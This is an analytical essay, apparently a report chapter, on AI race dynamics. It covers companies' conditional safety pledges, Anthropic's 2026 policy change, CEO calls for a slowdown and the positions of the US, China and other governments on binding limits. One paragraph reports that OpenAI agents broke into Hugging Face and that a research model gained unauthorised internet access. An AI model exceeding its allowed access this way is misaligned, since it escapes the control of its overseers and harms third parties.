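Most later promises instead let a company do less if its rivals do less. They appear in *frontier safety frameworks*, company policies that match dangerous capabilities with safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind warned in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted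 similar ones.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta said it would stop developing a model if it couldn't adequately reduce the risk that the model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. A company that reached a dangerous capability second could therefore face a lighter test than the company that reached it first.

These frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was about to rewrite its own, so its 2025 clause may not survive. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu, made a broader pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The pledge has no exception for careless rivals, but it also has no penalties, and each company sets its own thresholds.

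### Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this as a promise to pause regardless of what anyone else did.

The first two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both allowed exceptions, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Readers were still arguing about the policy's original meaning in the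 comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky explained the 2026 version. One thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only when other companies delayed too.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge. An executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger a pause.

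They describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. It kept its existing safeguards, but for future dangers it now begins with weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if its rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. They reacted negatively at first, but came to think that candour was better than a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

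The present rules are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic firmly commits to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay until it has one or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
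- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

So the first of these delays applies only while Anthropic holds a lead. In any other situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, in a sentence it added in April. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

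Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" if competitors have weaker protections. In the July text, those words apply when a competitor has introduced a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. The practical difference is small, because the policy also contains no firm promise to delay when competitors have weaker protections.

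The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to AI research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That resembles the second test, though the test requires a doubling.

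Even above that threshold, the commitment for a leader would rarely apply. Anthropic shared the top score on Epoch AI's index with OpenAI in October, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it would be hard to find clear evidence that nobody else will "soon" have a similar model.

The rule resembles the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which the leader waits until either safety research or the laggard catches up. The two differ mainly in what happens once the laggard has caught up. Under pacing, two companies tied exactly at the safety threshold both slow to the speed of safety research. Anthropic's policy firmly commits it to delay among equals only if there is evidence that all the relevant competitors are already careful.

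### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange and note Amodei's caveat that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge a month later followed from the same position, since Amodei was willing to slow down with the others but not to promise to do it alone.

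On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. By late September it had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Two chief executives followed on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman called for a slowdown, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Hassabis and Musk soon backed the idea too.

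On Epoch AI's index, two of these four men ran the companies tied for the lead and two ran companies that were behind, so the agreement included both leaders and laggards within the United States. All four companies were ahead of China, however, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage" or the American lead. A limit that preserves everyone's position is much easier for those near the front to support, and critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, saw a rare moment of agreement among the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate.

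Amodei's plan has three steps. The first, and the only one Anthropic promised to take alone, would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have. The second is common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

Amodei's November essay turned the second step into an outline for legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In an October roadmap, Anthropic had promised to publish by 15 January 2027 a policy framework on the pace of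 development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI was the first to pause, halting some training for two weeks in August after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI was at or near the front of the race at the time, but the pauses are weak evidence of whether a lead makes a company careful, because they followed specific failures that might also have led a laggard to stop.

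Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

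Lifland measured the delay differently and got a far smaller number. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its nominal length, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants for everyone would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The effect accumulates because the wait recurs with every model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

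Amodei and Lifland may both be right. A six-week delay could cost Anthropic sales by letting a rival release its next product first, even if it barely delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, when Anthropic might be improving models it had already pretrained. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could answer the question better if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

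Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause should cost it revenue, but a company can keep using an unreleased model internally, and its rivals can't copy the model.

### Nvidia, Meta and the Chinese labs

Nvidia is in a different position from the companies racing to build AI because it sells chips to most of them and earns more when they all build faster. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been one of the most persistent critics of Amodei's warnings. In 2025 he accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

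Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have accepted some obligations. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These commitments are voluntary and milder than a speed limit.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing, security and transparency. None of these commitments involved slowing down. It is less clear what the heads of Chinese labs think about pacing. Stan's account of the reaction to Amodei's September essay quotes a ministry and three researchers, but none of the researchers runs a leading lab. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.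 Anthropic also wants the US government to preserve the American advantage in computing power, so a Chinese developer would have commercial reasons to distrust the proposal even if it shared the fear behind it.

### Safety grades and rank

If a lead gives companies more time to work on safety, the leading companies should be more careful than the laggards. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index*. The table shows the overall grades from December 2025 and a rough ranking of the companies' models at the time.

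| Company | Grade | Standing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Leading group |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leading group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Leading group |
| xAI | D | Close behind |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | Months behind |
| Meta | D | Months behind |
| DeepSeek | D | Months behind |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Months behind |

The three leaders got the three best grades, which fits the theory. But leading companies also have more money, more staff and more regulators watching them, and any of these could raise a grade. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which may lower the grades of Chinese companies, whose disclosure habits differ. The institute also campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. The sample is small, at eight companies.

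Changes in rank are more informative. Anthropic also had the best grade in the first edition, in December 2024, when it trailed OpenAI's reasoning models, though the whole group was mediocre. xAI briefly led in July 2025, when its Grok 4 came top on several benchmarks, but this evidently didn't make it cautious. It released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers normally publish, and added one only in August.

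### Beliefs, business models and cheap talk

The consistent difference between Anthropic and xAI suggests that what founders believe and build into a company matters a good deal. Beliefs don't explain everything, since Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry and xAI still got a D.

Beliefs can also make a company's behaviour depend on its rank. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of things going right if it leads a fast race, and a 60% chance if someone else does. It would gladly slow down with everybody else, but it would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Each company can believe this about itself. The commenter also guesses that Anthropic has become more willing to slow down because Chinese companies are falling behind, which would make it an example of a leader using its lead for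 safety.

Anthropic favoured rules on testing and disclosure before it had a clear lead. It gave qualified support to SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed SB 53, a milder California law on transparency, in 2025. It asked for a slowdown only once it was ahead, though by then models were also far more capable.

Business models predict the resistance of Nvidia, Meta and Mistral fairly well. They are less accurate for OpenAI and Google, which opposed SB 1047 even though they sell access to closed models, much as Anthropic does. A company's rank in the race is also hard to separate from its business model, because publishing weights is a good way for a laggard to win users from a leader.

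The employees' letter points to another influence, which is that researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This pressure could move leaders and laggards together, as happened in September. Amodei thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead, but admits that it also works from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could then set an example from second place, without speeding up the race by leading it.

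Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody, so that sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. The answers at Davos were cheap talk, because everyone knew that the other companies weren't about to pause. Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave up little more by backing Amodei's essay.

Some of Anthropic's actions were more expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei defended the company in October by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled firms. Holding back Mythos was a real delay. Turning away the firms probably cost revenue, but it also denied a rival country Anthropic's best technology, so a company that cared only about its lead might have done it too.

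Lobbying is a harder test, because a company can quietly lobby against its public statements. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later Amodei wrote in an essay that a federal bill should mainly set minimum standards, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Either Anthropic had changed its mind or the essay was more generous to the states than the draft. If Congress takes up a bill, the company's lobbying will show which explanation is right.

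## Governments' positions on binding limits on AI, 2023 to 2026

Only a government can force a limit on an unwilling company or negotiate one with another country. The United States leads the race among countries, and its government has mostly opposed binding limits. China's government has regulated its own AI companies for years, but objects to calls to slow down.

### From safety summits to "Winning the Race"

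In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered American developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing power, and the order did not limit how much developers could use.

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it didn't commit them to any limit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries, including the United States but not China, signed a statement agreeing to work on defining the point at which AI's risks become severe.

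In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one limit, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It applied equally to both countries and did not restrict AI development, so neither had to worry about its place in the race.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in which Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected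 all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States have still gone further than the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither law limits how fast a company can develop AI.

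### Trump's shifting remarks

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). He also called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

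Shortly before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, which is more plausible than the literal reading that he wanted a freeze.

His tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails" provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

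Trump has fairly consistently judged limits on AI by how they would affect the American position against China, but his estimate of the danger has varied more. He called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press, and by November he was saying that AI's "bad elements" had to be managed carefully.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

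On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* The accord led to the six companies' December promises about safety teams and auditors, and Reuters reports that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could meet all of these commitments without slowing its AI development.

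Members of Congress have proposed going further, though none of their proposals had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
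- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The third comes closest to pacing, but it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months, more than twice the average American lead over China.

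### Why the leader's government resists limits

The reasons American officials give for their position suggest several ways in which a simple model of the race goes wrong. Under such a model, one might expect Washington to ask for limits and Beijing to refuse them. The first section's table showed that a freeze preserves the leader's rank, and in the one-shot race model a binding safety rule gave the leader five times as much as the laggard.

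Some officials doubt the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* values a halt at zero for both sides. With the same values as before (10 for winning and 90 for the harm of a catastrophe), a race is worth 6 − 96*q* to a leader with an 80% chance of winning, where *q* is the risk of losing control. The leader therefore prefers the race if it puts that risk below 6.25%. A president who thinks the fear is a hoax would put it well below that.

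Other officials argue that China would keep going. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs held accountable but thought staying ahead was important. Vance told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he didn't know whether the government should pause a dangerous AI project, because China might not pause too.

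This is a good argument against stopping alone for a long time, but a weaker one against a pause too short for rivals to catch up. It doesn't count against a mutual, verified limit, which Amodei eventually wants.

A third reason is that the government expects leadership to become more valuable. The Action Plan argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A freeze would protect the American lead but also stop it from growing. If the administration believes that its advantage in computing power will soon matter more, it has less reason to accept limits now. Kokotajlo gave much the same reason for doubting that Washington would accept Plan A.

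Officials also distrust the companies asking for rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, which makes a binding limit seem unnecessary.

These public reasons may not be the real ones. In January 2026 the administration moved to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a government that cared only about its lead would not have done. The administration evidently also cares about chip sales and good relations with Beijing.

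### The right to develop AI

In its main proposals, China has sought access to AI as well as safety. In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, under which all countries would have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. The initiative opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before the announcement. The initiative also called for testing, grading AI systems by risk, and keeping AI under human control.

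Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, three days after the US government published *Winning the Race*. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's accompanying action plan supported open-source models, help for developing countries and shared safety standards.

In 1967, countries without nuclear weapons asked for civilian nuclear technology in return for signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and giving up the bomb. China also seeks access to technology in its proposals, but it doesn't offer to give up any kind of AI in return.

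China does restrict its own companies. It has had a register of algorithms since 2022. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content and data, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. Much of this is political censorship, which wouldn't help with a system that escapes human control. But in September 2026 the government published a third edition of its AI safety governance framework. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that the new edition covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors. The first two editions were guidance rather than law.

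The researcher Gabriel Wagner told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, added that neither government seemed ready for a real loss of control. Beijing's opposition to a slowdown therefore can't be explained by a general dislike of regulation or ignorance of the risks.

### What Beijing said about the slowdown

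On 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry responded to the American calls for a slowdown. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" and said that all parties should "jointly promote the open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

The English version is a little harsher than the Chinese. The original, in the Xinhua report *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (曹 and 吴, 2026), refers to spreading "threat narratives", which could mean stories about AI as a threat or about China as one.

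It's also unclear which proposal Guo was rejecting. According to the Chinese report, he was answering a question about Altman's and Musk's calls to slow down. According to BNN Bloomberg, the question was about Amodei's essay, in which Amodei also called for chip controls. Guo's quoted remarks don't mention a slowdown or chips, or accuse the United States of trying to preserve its lead.

On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", in response to American accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The statement, carried in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), also accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and threatened countermeasures. It added that the ministry was willing to hold constructive talks with the United States about AI's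 risks, on equal terms. Stan reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof of American "technological hegemony", but the essay appeared three days after the statement.

The clearest claim that a slowdown would lock in the American lead came from a commentator, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua. According to Qi, Ma told the state-run Global Times that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". Ma also predicted that no company would slow down. This complaint differs from an objection to a freeze, which would stop the Americans too, because Ma expected them to continue developing AI while others stopped.

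OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay have since provided evidence against Ma's prediction. But Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay achieves little, which suggests that Ma wasn't far wrong.

Xiang Ligang, by contrast, objected to the combination. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that his measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. A Chinese reader would dislike that even without suspecting hidden motives. The News International reports a further reason from Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't accept a pause shaped by American firms.

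### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met at the White House ten days after the response from China's Foreign Ministry. Xi said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also wanted AI to stay under human control. Xi thus sounded more open to limits than Trump did, even though China had just dismissed a slowdown.

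The White House announced that the United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Chinese Commerce Ministry had said that the two presidents had already agreed to hold a dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel.

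Neither the U.S. nor China announced a limit on AI development. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

An incident channel doesn't change any country's position in the race, so a laggard's fear of being locked in behind the leader gives it no reason to refuse one. A channel may help contain an accident, but setting one up is weak evidence that limits will follow, because the United States and the Soviet Union installed their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements on strategic arms nine years later.

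By early December, nobody outside the two governments seemed to know whether the arrangements were working. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November summit in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

### "Development is paramount"

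Several senior Chinese experts discussed the American proposals at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, was the bluntest. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

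Gao did accept some restrictions. According to Kanchwala, he wanted them for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. His position is closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggest, since Amodei's November essay proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But Gao would restrict a system once it shows a dangerous property, while Amodei would slow the process that might produce such a system. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, said waiting is difficult because a company may not know in advance when its model will cross a limit.

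Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. He also called for mandatory incident reports, and wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident so that they could use their new channel.

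Gao and Gong advise the government but don't speak for it. Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), covers the opening speeches and Hong Kong's role in global governance but leaves out the panel's rejection of a slowdown. If Beijing had meant the remarks as an official message, Xinhua, its main news agency, would probably have reported them.

### Governments further behind

In November 2023, when European negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In a joint paper that Reuters obtained, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France hoped its developer Mistral would catch up, and Germany hoped the same of the smaller Aleph Alpha. After negotiators agreed on the Act in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained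 that Europe would regulate "things that we will no longer produce or invent".

Member states nonetheless approved the Act unanimously in February 2024. Its strictest duties for models apply only to those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini had reached that threshold, so European companies could build larger models for some time before the duties applied to them. This worked a bit like the delayed duties in the Montreal Protocol, although the Act's duties would apply to any laggard whose models passed the threshold.

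Britain has moved in the other direction. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because the text said too little about national security. On 30 November 2026, in a speech titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

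Burnham's wording on human control is very close to Xi's, so China might sign a statement of principle, but none of the four subjects requires anyone to slow down. Britain hasn't bound its own companies yet either. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

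India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that list "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles, and concluded that it didn't need a separate AI law for now. It wants to use AI for economic development, and its developers are far from the frontier.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have been more interested in buying chips than in negotiating limits. In November 2025, the United States authorised a company in each country to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. These laggards accepted conditions in return for technology, as in Stafford and Trager's pact. But the requirements mainly protect the chips from misuse or diversion, and the two countries can develop AI as fast as the chips allow.

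### How well lock-in explains these positions

Chinese critics object that a slowdown would preserve the American lead and, separately, that chip controls would increase it. An example shows how these two effects interact. As in the first section, the leader starts at 100 and gains 2 points a month, while the laggard starts at 90. The table shows the leader's advantage after ten months, assuming that a slowdown halves both sides' speed and that chip controls halve only the laggard's.

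| Policy | Laggard normally gains 2 points a month | Laggard normally gains 3 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Slowdown only | 10 | 5 |
| Chip controls only | 20 | 15 |
| Both | 15 | 12.5 |

A slowdown locks in the lead if the laggard is catching up, because the laggard would otherwise have drawn level. If the laggard is only keeping pace, a slowdown doesn't change the gap in points. Many Chinese commentators think China is catching up. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Ma's charge therefore makes sense for somebody who believes that figure.

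The chip controls do more damage in both columns. And once they are in place, adding a slowdown shrinks the gap, since it takes more points from the leader than from a laggard that the controls have already slowed. A Chinese government that expected the controls to continue regardless, and cared only about the gap, should therefore welcome a slowdown. (These speeds are invented, and the result could change if a slowdown came with tighter controls than China would otherwise face, which is what Amodei proposed.)

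China's objection to chip controls is clearly separate from any objection to a slowdown, because Xi was already complaining about coercive measures in 2023, when no government was proposing a slowdown. It is harder to tell whether China would object to a slowdown if there were no chip controls. The best evidence is from Hong Kong, where Gao and Gong rejected a slowdown and, in the published accounts, did not mention chips. But Gao argued that AI is too useful to delay, which would be a reason to reject a slowdown even if China were level or ahead. The laggard in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has a similar reason to keep going, because every improvement raises its income. Gong's remark about vested interests is closer to a complaint about lock-in.

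Other governments fit the lock-in account unevenly. France and Germany fit it fairly well, since they resisted rules while they hoped to catch up and then accepted rules that applied first to the leaders. India's position fits too, but a wish for economic growth explains it equally well. Britain is behind and wants an agreement anyway, perhaps because it has less hope of leading and would still suffer from other countries' accidents. The American government fits worst. If a slowdown were such a good way to preserve the American lead, one would expect Washington to propose it, but Trump said it could help China get ahead.

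In the article, Qi responds that the companies and the government both want to contain China and differ only in method. That may be true of some officials, but this explanation makes the theory very hard to test, because both American support for a slowdown and American opposition to one would count as evidence for it.

An offer of an equal slowdown without new chip controls would be a better test, because if Beijing refused it, the controls could not be the whole explanation. Altman came closest to making such an offer when he suggested, as Forlini reports, that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, but he couldn't make an offer on behalf of the United States. As of early December 2026, Washington had not offered China a slowdown on any terms.
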